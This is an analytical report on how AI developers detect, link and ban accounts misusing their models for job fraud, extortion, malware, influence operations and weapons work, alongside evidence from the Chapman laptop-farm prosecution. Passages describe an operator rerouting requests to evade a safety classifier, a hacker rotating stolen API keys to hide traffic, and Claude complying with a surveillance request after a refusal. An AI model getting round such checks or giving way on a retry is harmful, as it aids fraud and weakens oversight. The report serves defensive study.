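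The people behind another North Korean campaign, known as Contagious Interview, pose as employers instead of job applicants. They offer programmers jobs and send them coding tests with malicious software hidden inside. On 22 October 2024, somebody connected with the campaign created four accounts on Anthropic's service. Automated systems banned two of them immediately, and the user abandoned the other two. Anthropic presents the case as a success for automatic detection, and its summary reads as though the systems had stopped all four accounts rather than two. Because the user never entered a prompt on any of the accounts, Anthropic had to infer the user's aims from the campaign's past methods.

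How Anthropic first found GTG-2002, the extortionist, is less clear. The only hint comes in a later case study about a Chinese hacker who attacked Vietnamese organisations. Anthropic says it identified that hacker, "like with the first case", through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning that investigators searched for offenders without waiting for an alert. GTG-2002 is the first case in the document, so the phrase probably refers to him.

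OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to either of the job schemes it reported, but it does explain how some other investigations began. A tip from an industry partner led it to a group of suspected North Korean hackers, and it began investigating a scam in Cambodia after hearing from Meta. The scammers offered people well-paid work writing fake reviews, then demanded a fee before letting them withdraw their supposed earnings.

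| Case | First lead | Further evidence | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT workers (Anthropic, August 2025) | Public reporting | Intelligence that other organisations shared privately | Banned the accounts; improved its tools for matching indicators |
| Contagious Interview (Anthropic, October 2024) | Automatic detection; trigger not stated | Network addresses and domains already in public reports | Banned two of four accounts; the user abandoned the others |
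| Malware author (Anthropic, August 2025) | Clio, a tool for analysing usage | Copies of the malware on a public scanning site | Not stated |
| GTG-2002 (Anthropic, August 2025) | Not clearly stated; possibly threat hunting | His instruction file and the work in his sessions | Banned the accounts; began building a classifier and another detection method; shared indicators |
| Job schemes (OpenAI, February 2025) | Not stated | Behaviour matching descriptions by Microsoft and Google | Banned dozens of accounts; shared findings |
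| Job schemes (OpenAI, June 2025) | Not stated | Behaviour matching public reports; apparent messages from contractors | Banned the accounts; shared findings |
| Suspected North Korean hackers (OpenAI, February 2025) | Tip from an industry partner | Links to unknown malicious files in a user's code | Banned the accounts; sent the links to a scanning service |
| Virology platform (Anthropic, May 2026) | A classifier blocked a grant application | Military institute named in the application; traffic from unsupported countries | Banned the accounts; helped take down the relay networks |
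| GTG-27005, drone software (Anthropic, 2026) | Internal investigation into weapons work | Nine linked accounts; tests on real hardware | Banned the accounts |

### Matching indicators

A developer matches indicators by collecting email addresses, network addresses and domains that belong to known offenders and comparing them with its own account records. It can do this when somebody signs up, or search existing accounts whenever it receives a new list. Matching reveals which accounts share an address or domain with a known operation, but not what their users did with the model.

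Anthropic could probably ban the Contagious Interview accounts so early because the user had connected through addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic doesn't say that these triggered the bans, but its systems had little other information about the user before the first prompt.

Some indicators are much stronger than others. An email address usually belongs to one person, so the phishing address tied to a ChatGPT account in OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) is a strong link unless somebody had hijacked the user's email. A network address is weaker evidence because internet providers reassign addresses, so an old one may now belong to someone else, and a VPN (a service that routes customers' traffic through its own servers) can give many unrelated customers the same address. Several overlapping indicators are stronger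 evidence than one. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), indicators from a group of Korean-language accounts overlapped with those in a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

An error in a list can produce false matches at every company that uses it, for example if the compiler has mistaken an honest freelancer for a North Korean. The method also misses offenders who use new email addresses and connections, because an operation's traces can go on a list only after somebody has caught it. After the IT worker case, Anthropic improved its tools for collecting, storing and comparing indicators from public and private sources. Those tools should make it harder for a banned worker to return with an old email address, but they won't help much against new recruits whose addresses aren't on any list.

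Stolen access causes a different error, because an investigator who traces a stolen key finds its owner instead of the attacker. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029 attacked European political parties and media. He ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill that use to the customer. According to Anthropic, his software switched between keys so that his traffic blended in with their owners' traffic.

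### Linking accounts through shared infrastructure

In linking, investigators start from an account they already suspect and search for others that share something with it, such as a payment card, a server or a login address. The resulting cluster can expose an operation that would look small or harmless in any single account. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while producing fake political news. A French advertising agency ran about 70 news websites that seemed independent, but Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account through their shared hosting setup.

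The main risk is mistaking a cluster of accounts, or even a single account, for one person. In 2026 Anthropic investigated an account that had written a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Its logins came through proxies (machines that relay other people's traffic) that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together the customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had produced the whole application in about an hour.

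The same thing can happen with much larger clusters. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, but some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy networks. Shared infrastructure is good evidence that users bought access from the same supplier, but investigators need more evidence to conclude that the users work together.

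### The drone programmers and their eight other accounts

In mid-May 2026, a small group of programmers in Russia began using Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it so that an onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. They trained the image recognition on footage from the war in Ukraine and tested parts of the system on real circuit boards. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-27005, linked nine accounts to it, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

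A review of each account's conversations could have cleared eight of the nine accounts at any time, because nothing in those eight would have revealed the drone project. It might also have cleared the ninth before May, because the group had created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, months before the project started.

Linking the accounts helped Anthropic work out who the programmers were. It concluded that they were a specialised freelance team that did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. The eight ordinary accounts presumably contributed to that conclusion, since a military research unit would be less likely to take on unrelated freelance jobs. The group claimed to have funding from the Russian Ministry of Defence and other state sources, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

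Linking accounts also lets a developer stop a group from continuing under another login. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the people involved, so it presumably banned all nine here. That was a sensible precaution if the same few people used all of them. But Anthropic doesn't say how it linked the accounts or how many people held them. Some of the other eight may have belonged to colleagues who built websites and knew nothing about the drones.

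Anthropic had another reason to act in this case, because the group had used rented servers to get around its block on users in Russia. That reason wouldn't apply in a country where Anthropic offers its service. Suppose nine freelancers rent desks in a Warsaw office and share its internet connection, and one of them starts designing weapons. Banning every account at that address would punish the other eight for sharing an office. Better evidence would be a shared payment card, which suggests they belong to one business, or shared project files, which suggest they worked on the weapon together.

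The suspected North Korean workers raise a similar problem. If a worker asks only for help with tickets and code, his account looks like one of those eight, and a link to a known persona may be the only evidence against him. The same link could implicate an honest programmer he had paid to finish a job. Investigators would need other evidence to determine whether that programmer knew about the false identity.

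A developer has stronger grounds for a ban when the same account contains both ordinary and abusive work. OpenAI banned several accounts connected with Iranian influence operations. The users of some accounts wrote propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help designing materials for teaching English and Spanish. Each of those accounts contained propaganda that justified a ban. The lesson plans were also useful to investigators, because other researchers had connected earlier Iranian operations with people who used to teach English.

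### Classifying and grouping conversations

A classifier is a program trained on examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. It takes an exchange between a user and a model and returns a label or score. If the score is high enough, the developer's system can block the answer or send the exchange to a reviewer.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. It also blocked every related exchange, but investigators kept looking because the application described civilian researchers while placing the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

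Blocking can also make later detection harder. The platform's operator got back onto Claude within days of the bans and changed his software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, where Anthropic's classifier can't flag them.

Anthropic built new classifiers and other detection tools in response to its August 2025 cases. After the GTG-2002 case, it began developing a classifier specifically for that kind of activity, along with a second method meant to bring similar behaviour into its routine enforcement. After catching the British ransomware seller, it added ways to detect users who upload, modify or generate malware. A classifier modelled on GTG-2002 should work well against someone who uses one AI assistant to break into networks, sort the stolen files and write ransom notes, but it would have much less evidence to use if that person wrote the notes without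 AI.

Anthropic hasn't published results for these tools. It had caught more data thieves by September 2026, including the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, but it says only that it "detected and banned" their accounts. The new classifier may have found them, or someone may have reported them to Anthropic.

Classifiers search for harms that a developer has already defined, but grouping similar conversations can reveal activity that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool it describes as automated and privacy-preserving. Tools of this kind generally use a model to summarise each conversation without personal details, then group similar summaries and give each group a title. An analyst might receive a group titled "writing programs that avoid antivirus software" without having read anybody's messages. The analyst must then identify the particular accounts involved,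 and Anthropic doesn't explain how it did so in the one August case it credits to Clio.

That case concerned a Russian-speaking developer who disguised malware as a video-call app and as cryptocurrency trading software. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, copies submitted from Russia, Britain and Ukraine appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Anthropic thinks this suggests the malware may have been in active use. The developer or his customers could also have uploaded it to test whether antivirus products would detect it. In either case, the uploads are evidence from outside the conversation that he had turned the code into a program.

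Grouping conversations by subject works for malware requests because comparatively few people make them. It would not identify a North Korean worker repairing a checkout page, because that conversation would be grouped with thousands of legitimate repairs. If the tool hides very small groups to protect privacy, it may also hide an offender whose methods are unusual. Students and security researchers also write about malware, so someone still has to find out who the users in a group are and what they intend.

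### What human investigators add

An investigator starts with a lead, combines the account's history with outside sources such as social media posts, company records and other firms' reports, and then judges who is behind the account and how confident to be in that judgement. OpenAI calls AI a "force multiplier" for investigators. For instance, it used its own models to compare an article on an Iranian propaganda site with text from a ChatGPT account, and they rated the article as very likely a rewrite of that text.

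Developers often reason from details that don't fit a user's story. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, users drafted emails from a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. They also kept mainland office hours and connected through VPNs. The characters alone are weak evidence, since mainland Chinese people work in Hong Kong, but together the clues make the firm's story doubtful.

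Some users make detection easier by revealing what they are doing. A worker in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer", according to OpenAI. Members of a Chinese influence operation had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how they had set the operation up, and the steps closely matched what OpenAI had already seen the operation's accounts do on social media. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Blocks Global Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* quotes OpenAI as saying that it connected a set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups.

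Human investigation is slow, and it depends on where people happen to look. The Chinese hacker Anthropic found by threat hunting had used Claude during a nine-month campaign. Investigators can also make mistakes that are hard to notice, because once they suspect a programmer of being North Korean, his clumsy English and late hours may look like confirmation.

An investigation can continue after a ban. OpenAI believes that a Philippine marketing company it had banned for posting fake political comments tried several times to return. Investigators recognised the attempts from technical traces and behaviour, using what they had learned from the first set of accounts.

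### How far the reports can be trusted

The way a developer finds accounts affects what it can learn from them. Anthropic found the IT workers by starting from what others had published about them, so its sample favours people who had left traces that somebody recognised. Careful workers are probably missing, and the workers behind its figures on Claude use may be less skilled or less cautious than the rest. OpenAI attributed its accounts by their resemblance to Microsoft's and Google's descriptions, so those accounts aren't independent evidence that the descriptions are right.

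Neither company gives a detection rate, the share of all offenders on its service that it catches. A company can't know exactly how many it has missed, but it could estimate the number by comparing two separate detection methods. Suppose indicator matching finds 100 accounts in a scheme, a search of conversations finds 80, and 40 accounts appear on both lists. The search found 40% of the accounts that indicator matching found. If it also found 40% of the accounts that indicator matching missed, its 80 accounts are 40% of a total of 200. The two methods together found 140, so about 60 remain undetected. The number undetected would be higher if both methods tend to catch the same careless people, which seems likely.

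Anthropic's biology cases come closest to a systematic count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is more informative than a selection of striking cases because it includes the harmless results, but it omits any activity the search failed to connect with those institutions.

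The lack of published detection rates matters most when a company reports that it found nothing. Anthropic says that in its cyber cases it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce harmful use. The safeguards may well have worked, but readers can't tell how much of the result is due to offenders failing to misuse those models and how much is due to Anthropic failing to notice misuse.

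Anthropic's reports are more convincing where they include details that reflect badly on the company, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have left those out. In one Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic admits that Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and that it complied with another user over many sessions without any intervention.

Original transcripts are rare, although both companies publish some of the text and images that users generated. They explain some omissions. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and biological agents. It said the people involved were working scientists who could be harmed if named, and that it wasn't claiming they meant harm. For the fake dating apps, it published only technical details that it believed the studio controlled and that would be useful to others,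 and sent information about the app stores directly to Apple and Google. It doesn't explain why it simulated the prompts in its August 2025 cases. GTG-2002's real messages would have contained victims' records and working attack methods, which is a good reason not to print them. Anthropic could still let an outside researcher read them in confidence and report whether they support its interpretation.

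Some cases have outside support. The FBI and a law firm issued public warnings about a scam in which, according to OpenAI, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. After OpenAI shared what it knew about a romance scam, Meta said the activity seemed to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. Several antivirus companies now recognize the malicious files that OpenAI found through the suspected North Korean hackers, and they could examine those files themselves. In July 2026, Microsoft described how a Russian espionage group had attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic published its own account of the technique two months later.

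The two cases at the centre of the August 2025 report have less support. Flare's browsing histories and Recorded Future's videos confirm that North Korean workers use chatbots to get and do jobs, but they don't identify the accounts that Anthropic or OpenAI banned. Anthropic shared technical indicators for GTG-2002 with "key partners" but didn't publish them. Those partners may be able to check parts of Anthropic's description of the case, such as whether those indicators appeared in a victim's network, but the public can't.

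## What employers, investigators and payment records reveal

An employer has a remote worker's identity documents and login records, a courier knows where his laptop went, and a bank knows who owns the account that receives his pay. An AI developer normally has none of this information. Some of these records became public through the prosecution of Christina Chapman, an American who ran a laptop farm from her homes in Minnesota and Arizona until October 2023. Her indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman* (US Department of Justice), describes dozens of cases in which foreign workers were hired under Americans' names. One of them joined a national television network as "Daniel B.", a real man whose identity he had stolen.

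### One hire under a stolen name

Before the workers applied under somebody's name, they checked that the person's details were genuine. They looked up more than 1,700 Americans, including Daniel B., on one background-check website and used 56 of the identities. The website's owner could see all of those searches, which is more than any single employer could see. The number alone doesn't prove identity theft, because a busy recruiter or letting agent might run as many.

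The real Daniel B. had a criminal record, and employers asked about it. In November 2022 the worker asked Chapman to help him invent an explanation. She gave him one and asked about Daniel B.'s race. The worker replied that the real man was black and that he himself was Asian.

The employer's eligibility check could not reveal this. E-Verify, a government website, compares the details on a new employee's documents with federal records, but it can't compare the photograph on a state driving licence with the state's own copy. A match shows that somebody with that name and Social Security number may work in the United States, but not that the applicant is that person. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a recent marriage or a typing mistake can also cause one.

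The network's laptop arrived at Chapman's address on 16 November. The worker had told the company that he lived there permanently, although his licence came from New York. One such parcel means little, because people move and share houses. Dozens of parcels from different employers, for people with different names, would be much harder to explain, but each employer knew only about its own. Chapman labelled the laptops by hand with the company and the supposed employee's name.

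On his first day, she installed a commercial remote-control program so that he could use the laptop from abroad. He couldn't restart it remotely, so when the company's IT staff held a setup meeting, he asked her to join, stay muted and follow their instructions. She entered her name as Daniel and suggested blaming a faulty microphone if anyone asked why he was using two devices. (The indictment dates these messages to November 2023, after the FBI had searched her home, so the year is probably a mistake for 2022.)

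An employer can find remote-access software on a laptop it issued. IT departments use such software to help staff, and some employees use it to reach their office computer from home. But a new employee who is supposedly sitting in front of the laptop has little reason to install it on the first day.

The login address would not have exposed the fraud. Heith Janke, who leads the FBI's Phoenix office, explained in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Christina Chapman* that companies checking their logs saw the American internet address they expected. Amazon instead noticed a typing delay from a contractor whose laptop was in Arizona, according to Frank on Fraud (2025). His keystrokes took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers, when a few tens of milliseconds would have been normal. A bad internet connection can also cause a delay, and Amazon's security team treated it as a reason to investigate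 further.

Working hours can show that one person has several jobs, or that several people share one job. Two other companies had hired a "Daniel B." three weeks before the network did. Each could see when he answered messages and missed meetings, but people also miss meetings because of children or illness. Freelance platforms often have better records because they log time. IC3 advises them to look for accounts that stay logged in unusually long or report implausibly high total hours, though a long session could also mean that someone forgot to log out. It also warns clients that the person they deal with may change with the time of day.

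The network paid the person posing as "Daniel B." $121,213. Employers reported $154,716 in wages under his name for 2022 and 2023, so the tax authorities had a record of income that the real man never received. They could also see what different employers paid under one name, such as the $486,728 that "Asolelei T.", another stolen identity, apparently earned in 2022. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs E-Verify, received twelve work-eligibility checks on a "Lee Y." in less than nine months that year. A contractor who moves between staffing agencies may also generate several checks, but twelve is a lot, and no employer would have known about the other eleven.

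Banks can see whether the owner of an account is the person who supposedly earned the money. One worker using the name Jerry P. wanted Chapman to deposit his pay cheque. When she asked whose name was on the account, he answered "Anastasiia". Honest people also sometimes use a spouse's or relative's account. Chapman also signed payees' names on cheques and deposited them in her own account, which is much more suspicious when there are many payees and they are unrelated to her.

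The companies that moved the money abroad had records of who received it. Two of Chapman's alleged co-conspirators had accounts with addresses in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A lot of legitimate trade goes through Dandong, so an address there doesn't prove that North Korea got the money. But Chapman also shipped American companies' laptops to the same two people. Together, the payments and laptops are far stronger evidence than either alone, and an investigator needs both the payment company's records and the courier's to connect them.

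Cryptocurrency transfers are often public without showing the owners' names, so investigators need records from whoever exchanged the money. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a Russian who it alleges converted about $3.5 million for Alis, a company already under sanctions for its role in the scheme, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). An exchange dealer may have honest customers who are paid in cryptocurrency, so investigators also have to show where the money came from.

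### What the Chapman case established

Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors counted as victims 309 American businesses, two international businesses and 68 people whose identities the group had stolen, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

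In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged at least $6.8 million in revenue. By the time of the plea they had raised this to $17.1 million, which the US Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* describes as the workers' pay. That averages about $55,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. The $17.1 million overstates what reached the North Korean government because it includes the facilitators' fees. The judge ordered Chapman to forfeit about $285,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850.

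Prosecutors did not explain in either press release how investigators first found Chapman. Fox News claims that investigators noticed dozens of remote hires at one Arizona address. This is plausible, but the article gives no source and puts her fees at $800,000 or more, far above the amounts in the court's orders. Investigators had other possible leads. North Korean workers had left files about the scheme in an online repository, and a cybersecurity company had unknowingly hired nine contractors from the same group. CNN (2024) reported that a Ukrainian accused of running other laptop farms had mailed a computer to someone who gave Chapman's name.

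AI does not appear in the indictment's long account of the conspiracy or in either press release. The workers' files contained sample CVs, advice on cover letters and scripts for interviews, the kinds of help later operators got from chatbots. The conspiracy began in October 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out, so it didn't depend on chatbots at first. Some workers may have used them by 2023, but prosecutors didn't need to prove that because their charges concerned identities, wages and documents.

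Chapman's messages were the clearest evidence of intent. When one worker wanted her to collect a security badge from a defence manufacturer, she asked whether he was really the man named on it. He said no, and she replied, "So it's a stolen identity". She later received $200 for the badge, so one of her assistants apparently collected it anyway.

According to Fortune (2025), Chapman claimed before her sentencing that she had helped North Korea unwittingly. Her messages make it hard to believe that she didn't know about the fraud, since she wrote that she could go to prison for falsifying federal forms. But they don't show that she knew the workers were North Korean, because a facilitator can know that an identity is false without knowing who ultimately gets the money.

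Two government agencies escaped the scheme, partly because they required fingerprints, which a worker abroad could not easily supply. One worker got a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement through a staffing company but never submitted his fingerprints. Another was due to work for the Federal Protective Service. Six days after receiving instructions for a fingerprint appointment, he reported a death in the family, and he soon quit. This may have been true, but the agency didn't need to decide whether to believe him because it could wait for the fingerprints. A third worker got as far as a staff meeting at the General Services Administration, where he could do little more than introduce himself. The agency ended his contract within a week.

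### How facilitators changed the evidence

Since then, the workers have found people to take such tests for them. The FBI warned in October 2026 that they pay Americans in financial difficulty to attend video interviews and provide urine samples and fingerprints, according to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*. A fingerprint check can still confirm that the person who turned up is who he claims to be, but not that he will do the work.

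VOA also distinguishes between two figures from that month's arrests that are often confused. The 14 charges came from an Ohio case in which workers allegedly earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. The 187 devices came from searches of more than 40 homes in Texas, and the Justice Department didn't say whether it had charged anyone there. According to the Ohio indictment, the group arranged for an actor to attend an interview in person. One false employee also submitted a form, supposedly signed by a psychologist, to avoid appearing on camera. An employer can't treat every such form as a sign of fraud, because people with genuine conditions need the same arrangement.

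An applicant's documents can be genuine. John Kurrle, a defence contractor's employee in Virginia who held a top secret clearance, let foreign workers apply for jobs in his name and kept the work laptops at his home. He pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Potomac Local's *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). 조's Korean-language report, *미 방산업체 직원, 북한 IT 취업 사기 조력 혐의 인정*, gives more details from the statement of facts in the case. At least 88 applications led to nine job offers. One company withdrew its offer because the man on a video call didn't match Kurrle's age and appearance. Another paid about $4,800 for three weeks' work. Kurrle said he hadn't known of any link to North Korea.

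Kurrle's group got roughly one offer for every ten applications, while the North Korean cell that Nisos studied got one for every 2,200 applications. The two groups may have applied for different kinds of jobs, and prosecutors may have counted only the applications they could document. Still, the gap is so large that a genuine American identity probably helped these workers much more than a better-written CV did.

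AI has made some older warning signs less useful. In January 2025 the FBI advised employers to check CVs for typos and unusual wording. The July 2026 alert on IC3's website still lists awkward translation as a sign of a false applicant, but it adds that language models can now produce convincing profiles. Who owns the bank account and where the laptop is are still useful evidence, because a language model can't change either.

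The workers' equipment may also expose them. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped the FBI with the Texas searches, found that the workers had been disguising video equipment as an ordinary webcam since May 2026, according to Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*. They used the same device in several jobs, so employers who compared records could link those jobs. Some workers also passed the whole job to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, so even a recording of the person typing might not show a North Korean.

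Otto reports that the FBI recommends several layers of checks throughout employment, because no single sign is reliable and crude filters would exclude qualified applicants. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) cites similar advice from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to combine identity checks with controls on equipment, locations and access.

Several warning signs together are more convincing than one only if they don't share an innocent cause. An employee secretly working from Thailand may have slow keystrokes, odd hours and a foreign login, all because of where he is. His location wouldn't explain why his pay goes to a stranger's account, or why six other employers have sent laptops to his house. An employer may therefore learn more by adding a bank or delivery record to the login data than by adding another measure of his location.

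### When a hired worker steals data

A worker drawing a salary has good reason to behave like an honest employee, because a ransom demand would probably end the job. If his employer discovers or dismisses him, he loses the salary anyway, and any data he has copied may be his last chance to make money from the company. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water companies, quotes a January 2025 FBI notice warning that workers had extorted companies after being discovered on their networks. In some cases they had published the stolen code, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns*.

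A worker may steal data long before demanding a ransom for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* describes a case that the security firm Secureworks investigated. A contractor copied a company's confidential data almost immediately after starting work in mid-2024, and later sent his former employer a ransom demand threatening to publish the data. The theft can't have been revenge for losing the job, although losing it may have prompted the demand.

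Until a worker makes an extortion demand, his copying of code may look like ordinary work. The FBI acknowledged that programmers commonly copy company code to their own accounts, according to TechTarget's *DOJ indicts 5 individuals in North Korea IT worker scam*. An employer's logs can record what a worker copied, how much and where it went, but even a large copy may be innocent, because a new programmer may need much of the code to learn how the system works. A thief can also copy files without a chatbot's help, so an AI developer may have no record of the theft.

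Two of Chapman's workers left stronger evidence. "Marcus M." had worked at a clothing company for almost six months when, according to the indictment, data apparently began moving to internet addresses in Nigeria. Investigators counted 15 such transfers in under four weeks. A VPN could explain the apparent location, but not why data was leaving the company. "Darius W." joined a restaurant chain in October 2023 and took leave eight days later, saying his father was ill. He never returned. Between his first day and 9 November, he downloaded large amounts of company data. The indictment doesn't date the downloads precisely enough to show whether any happened during his leave, which would be especially suspicious. It mentions no ransom demand in either case.

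Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many hired workers turn to extortion. The US Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* describes charges against 14 people over an IT worker scheme and "related extortions". The group allegedly made $88 million, according to teiss, but this figure combines salaries with ransoms. Some workers steal without making a ransom demand. The department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* describes four men accused of getting remote jobs and then stealing more than $900,000 in virtual currency.

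The threats have also become more personal. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) cites an October 2026 notice in which the FBI reported that dismissed workers had sent death threats to former managers and their families. In isolated cases, workers had also tried to extort the people whose personal data they had taken. Such threats are clear evidence of a crime, but the salary fraud may have gone on for years before anyone receives one.

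### Passing evidence between institutions

Most organised information sharing goes through governments and security companies. The FBI encourages businesses to report suspected workers, and coordinators in its local offices exchange information with businesses. Industry bodies such as WaterISAC pass on the FBI's warnings. After the October 2026 charges, authorities identified email accounts the workers had allegedly used and urged employers to add them to their fraud-detection systems, according to The AZB's *US Justice Department Targets North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*.

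AI developers could use the same list. OpenAI and Anthropic already share some of their findings with other companies, and an email address may connect a ChatGPT account full of invented careers to a job application at a bank. The developer would then learn that someone had used the invented careers, and the bank would learn that its applicant had more than one. They could find the match without handing over all their users' conversations or applicants' files.

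Sharing names is worse than sharing email addresses or device identifiers, because many of the names belong to identity theft victims. If employers circulated a warning about Daniel B., the real Daniel B. could find it harder to get a job. The FBI suggests that people lock their identity in E-Verify, which makes it harder for someone else to use it to get a job.

Privacy law also limits what institutions can share. American law generally forbids the tax authorities to disclose a person's tax records, so an employer can't ask them how many other companies are paying Daniel B. Another federal law restricts when email and online storage companies can give the government the contents of customers' messages, and usually requires a warrant. It is less settled how far that law covers conversations with chatbots. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data. Preventing fraud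 can be one, but sharing one suspicious email address would be much easier to justify than sharing every applicant's CV.

Criminal investigations add delays because prosecutors often keep evidence secret until they have made arrests. The scheme in the Ohio case ran until about July 2025, but the indictment became public about 15 months later, in October 2026. An employer might still use the email addresses to discover whom it had hired, but by then the workers had had plenty of time to open new accounts.

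## When to act on a suspicion, and what it costs

An AI developer that suspects a user of fraud can ban them, have an investigator read their conversations, ask for proof of identity, or refuse one task and let them carry on. Any of these is unfair to an honest user, but doing nothing lets an offender continue. The right response depends on how likely the user is to be an offender, how much harm they could do, and how much of that harm the response would prevent.

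### Why most flags would be wrong

Offenders are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags honest people. Suppose a hypothetical AI developer has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to operators in a remote IT worker scheme. Its detector looks for work histories that contradict each other within one account. If it flags 90% of the operators' accounts and 0.1% of everyone else's, it produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of its flags are correct.

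Even if the detector caught all 100 operators, still only about 1% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave only about 1,000 false flags, and 8% of all flags would then be right.

The detector is still informative, because a flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operator by 900. This factor, the likelihood ratio, is the share of operators the detector flags divided by the share of honest users it flags (0.9 / 0.001). The odds before the flag were about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them to about 900 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.9%.

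Suppose the developer also checks whether an account has logged in from a network address that a known operation has used. Half of the operators have, as have 0.5% of honest users, because many customers of a VPN service share its addresses. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. If the address and the careers are independent evidence, an account with both has odds of 90,000 to 100,000, or a probability of about 47%. That group contains 45 operators and 50 honest users. If the developer acts only on accounts with both, it is wrong about half the time instead of 99 times in 100, but it misses the 45 operators who logged in from other addresses.

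Independence means that honest users with contradictory careers are no more likely than other honest users to have a suspicious address, and that the same is true among operators. Resold accounts can break this condition. A reseller who shares one account among a dozen job seekers fills it with different careers, and may also send their traffic through the same proxies that offenders use. If a quarter of the 10,000 falsely flagged accounts are like this, about 2,500 honest accounts have both signs instead of 50. The true probability that an account with both signs belongs to an operator is then under 2%, but a developer that multiplied the two ratios would think it was 47%.

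Investigators have the same problem with real evidence. In the 2025 case that overlapped with Trellix's report on phishing, OpenAI saw users writing mainly in Korean and working at hours that fit Chinese and Korean time zones. Someone who lives in Seoul normally does both, so the hours add little once an investigator knows the language. Many of the tasks were also ordinary, such as converting a browser extension from Chrome to Safari. OpenAI said the evidence was consistent with North Korean hackers but that it couldn't independently attribute the activity to them.

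### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that a user is an offender, C the harm from acting against an innocent user, and L the harm from leaving an offender alone. The expected harm from acting is (1 − p) × C, because acting does harm only if the user is innocent, and the expected harm from doing nothing is p × L. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than C / (C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer in the example should therefore not ban users for contradictory careers alone, since they have a 0.9% chance of being offenders, but should ban those who also have a suspicious address, since their chance is 47%. More than half of the people it bans will be honest. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think a wrongful ban does more than a twentieth as much harm as an offender does. Requiring 95% certainty would make sense only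 if a wrongful ban did 19 times as much harm as an offender.

The rule doesn't specify how to choose C and L, and the developer has poor incentives to choose them well. When it wrongly bans a customer, it loses one customer's fees, while the customer may lose a tool he needs for his job. Other people also bear most of the losses from salary fraud and ransoms.

Whether to act also depends on which suspicion p is the probability of. OpenAI banned the suspected IT workers in June 2025 without knowing their nationality. That was reasonable if the aim was to stop people from deceiving employers, because an operator with five invented careers is deceiving them whether or not he is North Korean.

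For responses milder than a ban, L should be only the loss that the response prevents. The figures below are again invented.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Loss prevented if he is an offender | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Request for proof of identity | 0.1 | 8 | 1.2% |
| Refusal of one task | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Ban | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |

A review takes away some of the user's privacy, though he may never notice it, and it can uncover grounds for a ban. A request for proof takes up his time and requires him to hand over documents. The threshold for a refusal varies most because it depends on the task. A refusal may prevent a lot of harm if the task is writing a ransom note, but it prevents almost none if the task is repairing a checkout page.

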